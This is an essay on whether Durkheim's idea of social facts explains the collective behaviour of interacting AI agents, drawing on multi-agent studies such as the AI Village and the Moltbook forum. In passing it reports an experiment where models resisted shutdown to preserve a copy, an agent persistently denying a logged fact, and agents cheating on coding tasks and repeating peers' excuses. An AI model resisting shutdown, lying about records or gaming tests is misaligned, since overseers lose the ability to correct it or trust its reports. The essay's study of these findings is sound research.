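# Durkheim's social facts and the explanation of collective behaviour in AI systems

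## Groups of AI agents and the choice of a level of explanation

Émile Durkheim, a French sociologist who helped found the discipline in the 1890s, held that sociologists must explain facts about a society by other facts about that society, not by the psychology of its members. He defined these social facts as ways of acting, thinking or feeling that exist outside any given individual and constrain individuals. His opponents, the methodological individualists, want every social phenomenon explained through the actions and reasons of individuals. For most of its history the dispute was about people, who are hard to study experimentally because nobody can rerun a town from the same starting point. In the last few years researchers have also been able to study groups of AI systems that write to one another, trade and work on the same files. Researchers can copy these systems, reset them, replay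 their conversations and look inside them.

### What an agent is, and how agents meet

A language model is a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. What it learned sits in its weights, a long list of numbers that normally stays fixed while the model runs. By itself a model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and the ability to act or send messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop: the agent plans a step, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the result, and goes round again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and turns the results back into text. (Words like "plan" describe the output here. They carry no claim about what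 goes on inside.)

In the AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents built on models from several companies share a group chat, email and documents for eight hours a day. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each session opens with a text telling the agent who it is, what its goal is, what the others have recently written and what its own memory file contains. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to choose what to add to the memory file. The next session starts from that file, so the agent may have to work out again anything it left out.

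Agents can affect one another through messages or any other channel they share. Two assistants that work for different employees can do so through a shared calendar or codebase, even if no one has connected them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports on 1,000 agents that worked through a shared database to reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When an agent in a market changes its price, its competitors have a new price to react to. On a social media feed, an agent sees what the accounts it follows have shared. From here on, "population" means a set of agents whose outputs can become one another's inputs, so a million separate chatbot conversations are not a population.

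Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands parts of a job to others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published the same month as their report, describes a large increase in populations of agents as imminent. It also says it is plausible that agents will interact with each other more often than people interact with each other or with agents.

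### Which individual?

A sociologist who studies a village does not usually have to ask what counts as one villager, but someone who studies a group of AI systems does have to ask what counts as one AI actor. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case set in 2030, in which a householder lets Claude, Anthropic's model, speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one actor, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

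*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists five candidates for the individual AI agent: the model, defined by its design and weights; the physical instance, the hardware that runs the model; the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware; the thread, the conversation even if the provider switches models halfway; and the persona, the character the model adopts. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip serves several conversations at once.

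Beckmann and Butlin ask where a mind might be, if there is one. An account of group behaviour can leave that question open, but it needs a unit that can receive something from its neighbours and respond. A running copy of a model can do this, unlike weights stored on a disk. Here, an "instance" means one running copy with its own context (the text it is currently working from), and "the individual" means the agent, an instance with a given role and memory. Where a memory file passes from session to session, as in the AI Village, the successive instances count as one agent. By this definition, there are eighteen Claudes in the story.

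Taking the single agent as the unit of explanation has a drawback. Many instances can share the same weights, so two agents that have never communicated may still act alike, and an observer could easily mistake the likeness for influence. For some purposes, the weights may also be the better unit. Arbel and colleagues point to an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted being switched off resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat the survival of a copy as important. If so, a tester who looks only at single agents could misread their behaviour.

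### The micro level and the macro level

A micro-level description of a traffic jam covers its individual members, such as the speed of each car, the gap in front of it, and how hard its driver brakes when the lights ahead turn red. A macro-level description covers the jam as a whole, such as how long it is and how fast it moves. The two can look quite different. A jam on a busy motorway often drifts backwards while every car in it drives forwards, and after a while it may contain none of the cars it started with.

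For AI agents, Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured both levels in the same system. They put 1,000 agents, all running one small open model, on simulated social networks. Each agent saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that had already shared it, and answered yes or no to sharing it too. The macro-level outcome was the fraction of agents that had shared the post when the spreading stopped. The micro-level quantity was a function

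*f*(*m*, *k*) = the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have shared it,

which Baumann and Starnini estimated by putting the same question to a single agent 200 times for each post and each pair of numbers.

Whether an agent shares a post depends on how many contacts it has, as well as on the proportion *m*/*k* of them that shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it (a probability of 0.01 at most), while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Using the full function, Baumann and Starnini could predict how far a post would spread and roughly how many initial sharers it needed to take off. When they averaged over the number of contacts, the prediction was wrong, and for three of the four posts it underestimated the number of initial sharers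 needed.

The inference from macro to micro is harder. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that observers can establish a macro-level regularity without learning which micro-level conditions are enough to produce it. Someone who had only watched the posts circulate could not have told how much of the spread was due to the shape of the network and how much to the way each agent responded.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

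People who disagree about groups are often answering different questions. The ontological question is whether a group is anything more than its members. The explanatory question is whether one can explain what the group does in terms of its members. The practical question is where to test and where to intervene.

A traffic jam shows that what a collective phenomenon is, what explains it and how to change it are separate questions. Hardly anyone thinks that a jam is an extra object on the road, since the position and speed of every car determine whether there is one. But someone who accepts this can still find a list of four hundred drivers' reactions useless as an explanation, and explain the jam by the density of traffic instead. An engineer who has to reduce the jam can lower the speed limit further back or teach drivers to keep longer gaps, and can choose between these on cost and results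 without deciding what kind of thing a jam is.

Writing on AI agents does not always keep the questions apart. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, open with a line they credit to Durkheim, "Society is not a mere sum of individuals." They want researchers to treat agent societies as an object of study in their own right, and they make it part of the definition of such a society that it shows patterns irreducible to its members. From experiments in which agents settled on shared conventions they then conclude that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone, and so should study it at the level of the society. That is a claim about explanation followed by advice about practice, and "irreducible" could belong to ontology as well. The advice might be sound even if the claim is false. (It is often cheaper to run the group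 and look.)

The claim also does not hold for every population, since Baumann and Starnini inferred the collective outcome from single agents. It is less clear how much this counts against Lee and colleagues. The agents on the feed had no memory and answered one question at a time. Baumann and Starnini note that a good match is unsurprising when agents have only the prompt to go on and the researchers have measured the parts of it that affect the answer. Lee and colleagues would not call such a population a society, because they require lasting interaction among agents that each pursue their own objectives. The result does not fully support either camp. The function *f* describes a single agent, as an individualist would want, but it predicts the outcome only because it includes the agent's social surroundings.

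*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) makes the more careful proposal that if repeated interaction among agents produces patterns that nobody can reduce to individual behaviour, researchers should study those patterns sociologically. It does not conclude that AI systems have a society. Nearly all of the difficulty is in establishing whether interaction produces such patterns.

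### Why AI safety has a stake in this

Developers mostly test one model at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, noted that AI systems are built and tested in isolation even though they will soon interact. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argued that this focus leads people to underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of agents. The practice has begun to change (Anthropic has since run experiments on groups of its own agents), but *Emergence World* (2026) still describes safety certification as the evaluation of single models, and warns that a model which passes alone may behave unsafely among models from other companies. If that is right, certifying each member does not show that the group is safe. But if a better test of the single agent would have caught the problem, developers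 can keep testing agents one by one and need only improve the test.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups into three types:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents that have the same objective fail to fit their actions together to achieve it.
- Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives differ, but are not wholly opposed, end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
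- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

In their own experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving practice, where drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on a rule for India that has them pull to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the extra training failed in two. Each specialised copy followed its training, so testing either one alone against its own country's rule would have revealed no fault. But anyone who compared the two rules could have predicted the blocked road. Although the failure occurs only when the two copies interact, one can still explain it entirely in terms of the individual copies.

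A messier case comes from the AI Village, where the agents built a game in which each of them secretly rolled a die every morning, and a one made it that day's saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a progress update to the group chat that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, and kept denying it after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Some of the other agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5 eventually apologised for spreading unverified information, though it had been right.

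Kozobarich regards many of the Village's failures as failures of the group and not of individual agents, but the distinction is less clear here. The false denial came from one agent, Sonnet, and a tester could have looked for that habit by testing Sonnet on its own. The other agents' retreat from a correct record is harder to classify. It happened in a group, but a tester might also have found it by showing a single agent a true log next to a confident denial, much as Baumann and Starnini told a single agent what its contacts had done. The Village is not a controlled experiment, so nobody knows whether such a test would have predicted what happened.

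When should researchers explain the behaviour of many interacting AI agents by facts about the group, and when by facts about the individual agents? Where does Durkheim's doctrine fail for agents that people can copy, reset, replay and inspect internally?

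## What counts as a social fact, and what is only a shared disposition

To explain a group's behaviour by facts about the group, we need a way to recognise such facts, and similarity between members is a poor guide. If a thousand agents open their messages with the same greeting, they may have picked it up from one another. But a developer may have told them to use it, or they may be copies of a model that would have used it anyway. Durkheim devotes the first chapter of *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) to much the same problem in people.

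### Durkheim's definition

Durkheim complains that people call almost anything that happens in a society "social". Everyone eats, sleeps and reasons, and society has an interest in their doing so regularly. If that made eating a social fact, sociology would have no subject matter distinct from that of biology and psychology. He reserves the word for practices that exist outside the individual (exteriority) and bind the individual (constraint).

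His examples of exteriority are everyday ones. A Frenchman did not invent the French language or the currency in which he pays his debts, and he may have to look up his own legal duties in the code. All of these existed before him and go on working whether or not he uses them. The same holds for every other member of the society, taken one at a time. (This is weaker than saying that French would survive if everybody stopped speaking it.)

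Constraint becomes visible when someone resists it, and a person who conforms willingly may never notice it. Courts punish people who break the law, and neighbours laugh at a man who ignores how people of his country and class dress. Sometimes nobody needs to react. An industrialist is free to use the methods of the previous century, but he will ruin himself if he does.

Critics objected that if constraint made something social, any physical environment would count, since people have to adapt to it. In the preface to the second edition, Durkheim replied that social constraint comes from the prestige of certain ideas, not the rigidity of matter. He also distinguished it from habit. Habits, including hereditary ones, can rule a person just as firmly, but they act from within, while social beliefs and practices act from outside.

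A social fact is usually widespread, but being widespread does not make a trait social. Durkheim writes of a collective phenomenon that "if it is general it is because it is collective", and he denies that it is collective because it is general. In his view, members have the trait because the group imposes it on them. He therefore offers another definition of a social fact, which he regards as equivalent: a way of acting that is general in a society and exists independently of the forms it takes in individuals.

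Durkheim recommends using statistics to observe social facts in a pure state. Every suicide and every marriage has its private circumstances, but these cancel out in the yearly rate, and he takes what remains to express a state of the group. But averaging removes only what differs between members, so what remains may have come from the group or may have been in every member from the start. This gap in the argument is easier to see with machines than with people.

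Durkheim also tells sociologists to treat social facts as things. By a thing he means anything, material or not, that people cannot understand by looking into their own minds and so must observe from outside. Previous generations made most institutions, so nobody alive can find the reasons for them by introspection, and people are unreliable even about the motives for their own acts. The instruction applies to AI agents without much change. If a researcher asks an agent why its group follows some rule, the agent will produce a fluent answer, and that answer is more behaviour to study.

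Durkheim meant his definition only to identify social facts by their outward signs, and he denied that it explained them. His rule that social facts are caused by other social facts is a separate claim.

### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a developer separately asks a thousand instances of one model to name a colour, and all of them answer "blue". The preference is general, but no instance got it from another, and if the developer deletes 999 of them, the last one will still answer "blue". This is a shared disposition, a tendency that each member has separately, for instance because they all come from the same training. In Durkheim's scheme it is closest to a hereditary habit, which works from within.

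A model learns from text that people wrote, so it may favour "blue" because people do. Durkheim thought that something similar happens to children. Adults make them eat and sleep at fixed hours, and in time this pressure produces habits that make further pressure unnecessary. He thought these habits were still social in origin. One could similarly argue that a model's English, or its taste in colours, is a social fact that it has absorbed.

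That seems right, but the society in question is the human one that produced the text. The training happened before there was any population of agents, and its result would have been the same whether the developer then ran one instance or a million. So a fact about human society may help explain the thousand identical answers even if no fact about the agents' society does.

### Tests that need copies

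Each of Durkheim's criteria suggests an experiment, provided that researchers can copy and reset the members of the group:

| Criterion | Experiment | What a shared disposition would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exteriority | Replace the members, one at a time, with agents that do not have the trait | The trait leaves with the old members |
| Constraint | Make one agent depart from the practice and see what it costs | Usually nothing |
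| General because collective | Put the same question to a fresh copy that has met no other agent | The copy shows the trait anyway |

These experiments can mislead, as the case of the thousand agents that love blue shows. If the developer replaces them with fresh copies of the same model, the preference survives a complete change of membership and looks like a tradition. The replacements must therefore have a different first-move preference, which is the choice an agent makes when it has no history with other agents. The constraint experiment can mislead too. Suppose that agents meet in pairs and score a point when they name the same colour. An agent that prefers red will fail to score in nearly every round because most of its partners name blue, even though no convention ever formed. The pressure on that agent is real, but it doesn't reveal how the majority came to agree.

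A convention that arises between agents is different from a shared disposition. In naming-game experiments, pairs of agents that score points when their names match come to share a name that nobody prescribed. A researcher can restart such a group from the same point many times. If identical agents settle on "blue" in one run and "red" in the next, the weights alone cannot have fixed the choice. If they settle on "blue" every time, the result is ambiguous. At first the convention exists only in the agents' memories, so it survives if one agent is reset but not if all of them are reset at once. Once an agent writes it into a shared file, it can outlast every instance. Durkheim similarly notes that laws and proverbs exist as formulas even while nobody is applying them.

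Suppose the developer requires every message to carry a certain header, and the software discards any message without one. This protocol is not a social fact about the agents, even though it is outside each of them, constrains them and is followed by them all. The filter stops a message as a wall stops a person, not through prestige. Durkheim also says that a social fact exists only after several individuals have interacted and produced something new, which the agents did not do here. The people at the company may have, in which case the protocol is a social fact about the company. To test whether the rule has become a practice of the group of agents, one could remove both the filter and the instruction. It has become one if later arrivals still use the header and the others ignore those who leave it out.

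Durkheim counts roads and the design of houses as social facts because they are ways of acting that have hardened over time, as when repeated traffic wears a road into the ground. This reasoning makes communication networks among AI agents hard to classify. An engineer can decide in an afternoon which agents may send messages to which others, and the resulting network will shape what the group does even though it did not grow out of anything the agents did.

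The clearest case of a social fact is a rule that newcomers adopt from the group. A researcher can take two identical copies of a model with a known preference for "red" and put one into a group that says "blue" and the other into a group with no settled word. If only the first changes to "blue", the group made the difference. The researcher can then remove the founders one by one. If the newcomers keep teaching the word to later arrivals after the last founder has left, the word no longer depends on any particular agent. An individualist may rightly point out that a readiness to copy one's neighbours is itself a disposition, which training probably gave to every copy. That disposition explains why the group has some rule, but not why the rule is "blue".

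### Two attempts to define the artificial case

In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, Şahin Bülbül proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a collective pattern that emerges from repeated interaction among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any single agent, and can then shape the behaviour of others. Bülbül thinks it is premature to call such a pattern a social fact in Durkheim's full sense, and warns that an agent that writes "I trust you" may not mean what a person would mean by it.

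The definition excludes the thousand identical preferences, because those agents never interacted. It also excludes the developer's header, so it is narrower than Durkheim's, which covers laws that today's citizens did not help make. The colour convention and the inherited rule both qualify. The requirement about single agents excludes very little. The spread of a post through Baumann and Starnini's simulated network was not the behaviour of any single agent either, but they predicted it from how single agents respond.

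Lee and colleagues define the society and not the fact. They set four conditions and say what each one keeps out:

- Individualised objectives: each agent must pursue its own or its user's interests, even against the others or the system. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of code do not qualify. Traders that all want the same thing, profit, do.
- Rules and governance: the agents must act under shared constraints. This excludes agents that roam the open internet for their users and deal with one another through improvised channels, with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes.
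- Autonomy: the agents must do the deciding. Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies make up, at most, a society of the firms that run them.
- Scale and complexity: many agents must interact over a long time. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and billions of separate chatbot conversations never affect one another.

By this standard, no true society of AI agents exists yet, as Lee and colleagues say. But a group that fails the conditions can still contain social facts. Durkheim found them in religious denominations, literary schools and occupational bodies, and he required only that several individuals had interacted. Suppose the planner, the programmer and the reviewer work together for a month and develop a file-naming convention that their replacements then adopt. That convention passes every experiment in the table, and it would be odd to rule it out because all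 three agents wanted the same code to work.

### Stable averages on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where, at least in principle, only AI agents may post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and agents use it to post in topical communities, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether taking part changes how an agent behaves. Its data include 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors, and 1.8 million comments, from the launch to 8 February. The paper puts the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million, so about 1.5% of them wrote the posts in the data.

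Li, Li and Zhou used a small language model to turn each post into a vector, a list of numbers, such that posts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures similarity: 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones. For every day they computed the average of the day's vectors. They then compared any two days in two ways:

centroid similarity = the cosine between the two daily averages

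pairwise similarity = the average cosine over all pairs made of one post from each day

After the first few days, the average content of the platform had settled, with centroid similarity staying close to 1. Individual posts remained as varied as before, and their pairwise similarity stayed low. Li, Li and Zhou call this a dynamic equilibrium.

This result alone tells us little about society, because agents that never read one another would produce it too. Suppose each post is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of unit-length vectors with mean *μ*, and *N* agents post every day. The expected pairwise similarity is then |*μ*|², and the centroid similarity is roughly

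|*μ*|² / (|*μ*|² + (1 − |*μ*|²)/*N*).

If |*μ*|² is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), the posts have little in common, yet the centroid similarity is about 0.69 with 20 posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. The average would seem to settle over the first days just because more agents were posting. As with Durkheim's suicide rate, a steady average does not show whether the cause is in the group or in each member.

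Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, gives another reason to be cautious about the steadiness. Kopteva took repeated samples of up to 750 posts from the Moltbook feed in April and May, and found that all the samples shared a strong common direction. After subtracting it, Kopteva found that the remaining content lost much of its similarity within several hours. So much of what stays constant seems to be whatever makes a post sound like Moltbook, and the rest changes quickly.

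### Does anyone on Moltbook listen?

The stronger evidence in Li, Li and Zhou comes from tracking individual agents. They split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half. Most agents changed little between the two halves, and the busiest changed least. Those that did change moved in different directions, away from the platform's average as often as towards it.

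Votes made no visible difference to content. For each run of ten posts, Li, Li and Zhou tested whether the next ten moved closer to the posts that had scored best and away from those that had scored worst. The results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Conversations had no visible effect either. When an agent commented on a post, its own next 20 posts were no closer to that post in meaning than its previous 20, and a comparison with random posts from the same day gave nearly the same result. The researchers also put up 45 posts that asked agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations for accounts or posts that existed.

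Li, Li and Zhou conclude that Moltbook has interaction without influence, and that an agent's course probably depends on its model or its initial prompt. In the terms used here, they found dispositions, which is a fair reading of the data. But they were asking about socialisation, meaning that taking part changes the agent, and Durkheim's definition does not require that. A rule can constrain people who never internalise it, and an agent may follow a local custom while a thread is in its context and stop afterwards. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes agents that, after others had disclosed things, went further and added details about family and personal history that nobody had asked for. It concludes that exposure to the context is enough, without the agent internalising any norm. Comparing an agent's posts before and after a conversation could miss this effect.

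Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for the platform's first month and found more signs of social behaviour. In 130 of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they found clusters of posts so similar in form that a language model used as a judge classified them as a norm. They also found complaints, which is what Durkheim would look for. On 9 February, posts for a token-trading scheme, each carrying the same block of machine-readable code, made up 96% of everything on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts about the scheme from communities unrelated to trading, and 305 of those posts complained, some bitterly, that spam had replaced conversation. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the flood of spam but had not been flooded themselves.

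These complaints might be sanctions, but a fresh copy of a model that belonged to no community might well complain too if shown a feed that is nine-tenths code, and nobody seems to have checked. The complaints also don't show that anyone stopped posting spam. Similar doubts apply to the recurring forms, which could come from a shared subject or prompt. Feng and colleagues also report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their highest-scoring post. This does not contradict Li, Li and Zhou, who tested what agents wrote, not how much. It is also weak evidence of influence, since any agent whose highest-scoring post came early will have written most of its posts afterwards.

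Two studies with longer records complicate the claim that nothing converges. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected nearly five months of posts and comments and analysed 30,076 regularly active agents. They measured how much an agent's posts within one week differed in meaning, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. In the groups they followed for eight weeks, Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49. The figure for agents fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. The distance between agents and their nearest neighbours also fell, but only by 0.0024 a week, and that decline became uncertain when Lai and colleagues compared older and newer agents within the same week. So agents mostly became more repetitive, and only slightly more like one another. An agent that keeps reading its own memory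 file could become repetitive even with no other agents on the platform.

### Sorting instead of influence

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, examined 42 communities over 100 days. The platform as a whole became more diverse, and the vocabularies of different communities drifted apart. Twelve communities became significantly more uniform in content, while eight became significantly less uniform. If agents had been adapting to their neighbours, those that stayed longest should have grown alike the most. But the agents active for at least ten of the 18 weeks did not converge significantly in any of the 12 communities that became more uniform.

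The change was in the membership. In 21,849 cases where an agent arrived in a community after the fourth week, its first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to that community's content, compared with 0.34 to that of another community picked at random. Agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40), and posts closer to the community's average received more votes. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities acquire their character through who joins and who stays, without any agent having to change.

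This comes close to the newcomer experiment, but it lacks the control. An agent on Moltbook writes with the current thread in its context. A person may take months to pick up the manner of a forum, whereas a language model can do it in one reading, and then its very first post will already fit. In that case the old members would show no gradual convergence either, because they had adapted on the day they arrived. To tell sorting from instant adaptation, someone would have to know what the newcomer would have written before it read anything. (Li, Han and colleagues did compare the public descriptions of agents with their first posts, and the descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation. But the full prompts are private.)

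If sorting is the explanation, Durkheim's vocabulary fits awkwardly. A community's style persists while its members come and go, which looks like exteriority, and votes may drive away members who write differently. But each remaining member writes as it would have written anywhere. The style is therefore a disposition of the members, and the fact about the group is that it selects for that disposition. Similarly, a monastery is devout partly because people who are not devout do not enter or do not stay, and we can know this without assuming that the monks influence one another.

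### The people behind the agents

All of this assumes that the agents act on their own. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell from public posts how much users steer their agents. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), an agent's owner writes configuration files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, so it works more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. It would then be unsurprising that an agent's opinions are hard to change, since it gets the same files every time it starts.

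Some posts may involve people more directly. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for them. The software that most Moltbook agents run on activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, and a person who prompts it at other times will make its posting less regular. For each author, Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which he counts as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which he counts as human-influenced.

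These percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent may post irregularly because its computer is unreliable or because its instructions tell it to post only when something interests it. Ning Li's classification had no significant association with promotional content or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts. He therefore relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which all agents had to log in again. But his paper reports in one passage that the human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that the autonomous agents resumed before the humans did.

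Other parts of the paper depend less on the timing method. Ning Li reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, and that four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, often within seconds of one another. He also traced six headline-making themes, including a crab religion and manifestos against humanity, to their first appearance. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The most instructive of the six is the phrase "my human", which occurred in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown and 4.4% after the restart. The phrase appeared in the platform's instruction file, in a suggestion to share something the agent had helped its human with that day. The agents were following a text they had all received, much like the header in the developer's protocol, although an observer could easily have taken the phrase for slang they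 had developed.

Owners' hidden influence does not always make agents more alike. Lai and colleagues found that owners who valued originality and kept feeding their agents new material tended to have the agents with the most varied output. The study is observational and the survey small (53 owners), but it suggests that some of the diversity on Moltbook also comes from outside the network.

### Influence and likeness in small teams

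Agents clearly influence one another in controlled teams, so the evidence from Moltbook does not show that they are incapable of it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), the experimenters randomly assigned agents to teams that were identical except for what one peer wrote. More agents cheated when the peer admitted to cheating, and fewer did when it reported the problem honestly. The honest peer had the larger effect. Agents that cheated also repeated the peer's excuse. Among cheating agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, 35.6% claimed that cheating was normal if the peer had said so, against 2.1% otherwise. Because assignment was random and the agents had no history together, the difference must come from the peer's message.

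The timing of the peer's message also mattered. Most agents built on GPT and Kimi had already cheated in their code by the time it arrived, too late to make a difference. Those built on DeepSeek and Qwen mostly began with an honest attempt, and the message did sway them. An evaluator who saw only the finished code would have found cheating in both groups, but much of it came from the agents' own disposition in the first group and from the peer's influence in the second. Even cheating prompted by a peer is not yet a social fact. Durkheim says in a footnote that an individual state which affects others is still individual. For the excuse to become social in his sense, the team would have to keep to it after the peer had gone.

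When agents become more alike over several rounds, the cause is often unclear. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put agents with different assigned personas into teams for five rounds and found that they became more uniform in three kinds of task, including hiring. If all the agents in a team run on the same model, they may be influencing one another, or each may be losing its persona and reverting to the model's default behaviour, as it might have done alone. The right comparison would be agents that run for five rounds without communicating with others. The same trend appeared in 16 teams that mixed different models, where a shared default is a less obvious explanation.

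A shared disposition is not ruled out, though, because different models may have the same one. Lai and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that the outputs of different models are far more similar than those of different people, and Jiang and colleagues, who found the same across more than 70 models. Jiang and colleagues attribute the similarity to training on human ratings, which most developers use in some form. So replacing the thousand agents that love blue with another company's model may not be a clean experiment, because the new agents may also love blue.

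The resemblance between agents matters most when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a piece of code, and each overlooks a certain kind of fault one time in ten. All three will miss such a fault one time in a thousand if their lapses are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that overlook exactly the same things. Forbidding the copies to talk to each other would not help, because each would make the error alone, although an observer who saw them agree might suspect that they had persuaded each other. Adding a reviewer with different blind spots would help, and it could be a model that writes like the others, since models with similar prose may still fail on different problems.

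Researchers can measure a shared disposition before the agents interact by asking each agent the same questions alone and counting how often two of them give the same wrong answer. Even unrelated systems are likely to share some wrong answers, because all of them do worse on hard questions, so the comparison should be between questions of similar difficulty. The agents can then discuss the questions and answer again. Agreement may be due to social influence only if it appears after the discussion and does not appear when each agent answers a second time alone.

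## Durkheim's argument that social facts explain social facts

In chapter 5 of *The Rules of Sociological Method*, Durkheim says that sociologists must look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, and not among the states of individual minds. For example, if newcomers pick up a word from a group, a researcher following this rule would explain the word by earlier social facts, not by the psychology of the members who use it. Durkheim adds that whenever someone explains a social phenomenon directly by a psychological one, we can be sure that the explanation is false.

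### The rule and a weaker claim

Durkheim's own example is the division of labour, which he explains by the size of a society and its "dynamic density", meaning how many of its members actually share a common life. He rejects the economists' explanation that people specialise because it makes them better off. He argues that a thing's usefulness cannot bring it into existence, just as a government does not acquire authority merely because everyone sees the need for it. As a society becomes larger and denser, people who do the same work compete harder, and the ways to escape this competition are specialisation, emigration, suicide and crime. He thinks most people specialise because their ties to their country, to life and to other people are stronger than the habits that hold them back from narrower work.

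These ties are states of individuals, and the explanation would fail without them, so the rule cannot mean that sociologists should ignore psychology. Durkheim even recommends that they study it first. He holds that human nature makes institutions possible but is too vague to give them their particular form. People wanted to survive long before they specialised, so he says the cause of specialisation was a change in the density of society.

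The rule is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that societies have properties their members lack. A town has a population density and a suicide rate, and no resident has either. Most individualists would accept this claim, but it does not settle what explains such properties. A school class has an average height, which is not a property of any pupil, but the pupils' heights explain it completely. Durkheim often proves the weaker claim and then proceeds as if he had proved the rule.

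### Bronze, water and the living cell

His best-known argument is an analogy with chemistry and biology. It has five steps:

1. When elements combine, the result can have properties that none of them has. Bronze is hard, though the copper, tin and lead in it are soft or malleable. A living cell consists of lifeless particles.
2. A society is a combination of individuals.
3. So a society can have properties that reside in the whole and not in its members.
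4. Only the whole can explain what resides in the whole.
5. So only facts about the society can explain such properties.

The first three steps give the weaker claim. Durkheim needs the fourth for the rule, but his own example of bronze contradicts it. Tin atoms are larger than copper atoms and distort the regular layers of a copper crystal, so the layers slide over one another less easily. This explains the hardness of bronze in terms of only atoms and their arrangement.

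Durkheim could reply that the arrangement is what matters, since he writes that the association of individuals produces social life and that the same elements produce different things when they combine differently. But many individualists would gladly accept an explanation that cites members and the relations between them. *Generativity and emergence* (2020) describes the issue between Durkheim and the philosopher John Stuart Mill as whether one can derive the properties of a social whole from those of its parts. That depends on what counts as a property of a part. Knowing how hard copper and tin are separately is not enough to predict the hardness of bronze, but knowing how their atoms behave next to each other might be. Baumann and Starnini could likewise predict the spread of a post from single agents because they had measured how an agent responds to its contacts.

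*Durkheim's social holism* distinguishes two versions of emergence, the idea that wholes have properties their parts lack. In the weak version, the properties of the parts can in principle explain the new ones. In the strong version they cannot, which the essay regards as mysterious, like the old belief in a special life force. The example of bronze supports only the weak version. The essay also shows how individuals might explain a social rule. If a man spits into his napkin at a formal dinner, the other guests, who share an aversion to this, show their disgust and stop inviting him. Their attitudes and reactions are enough to explain the rule's force. They do not explain why the guests came to find this particular act disgusting, which Durkheim would trace to the manners of the previous generation.

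### Pressure from outside

A second argument starts from constraint. Social facts press on the individual from outside, so this pressure cannot originate in the individual. With the individual ruled out as the source, Durkheim says, "only society remains".

Here the word "individual" changes its meaning. Steven Lukes, in his introduction to the 1982 English edition of *The Rules of Sociological Method*, points out that when Durkheim calls social facts external to individuals, he usually means external to any given individual, but often seems to mean external to all of them. The premise is true in the first sense, and the conclusion needs the second. It is true that

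for every person *x*, the pressure on *x* comes from outside *x*,

but it does not follow that

the pressure comes from something outside every person.

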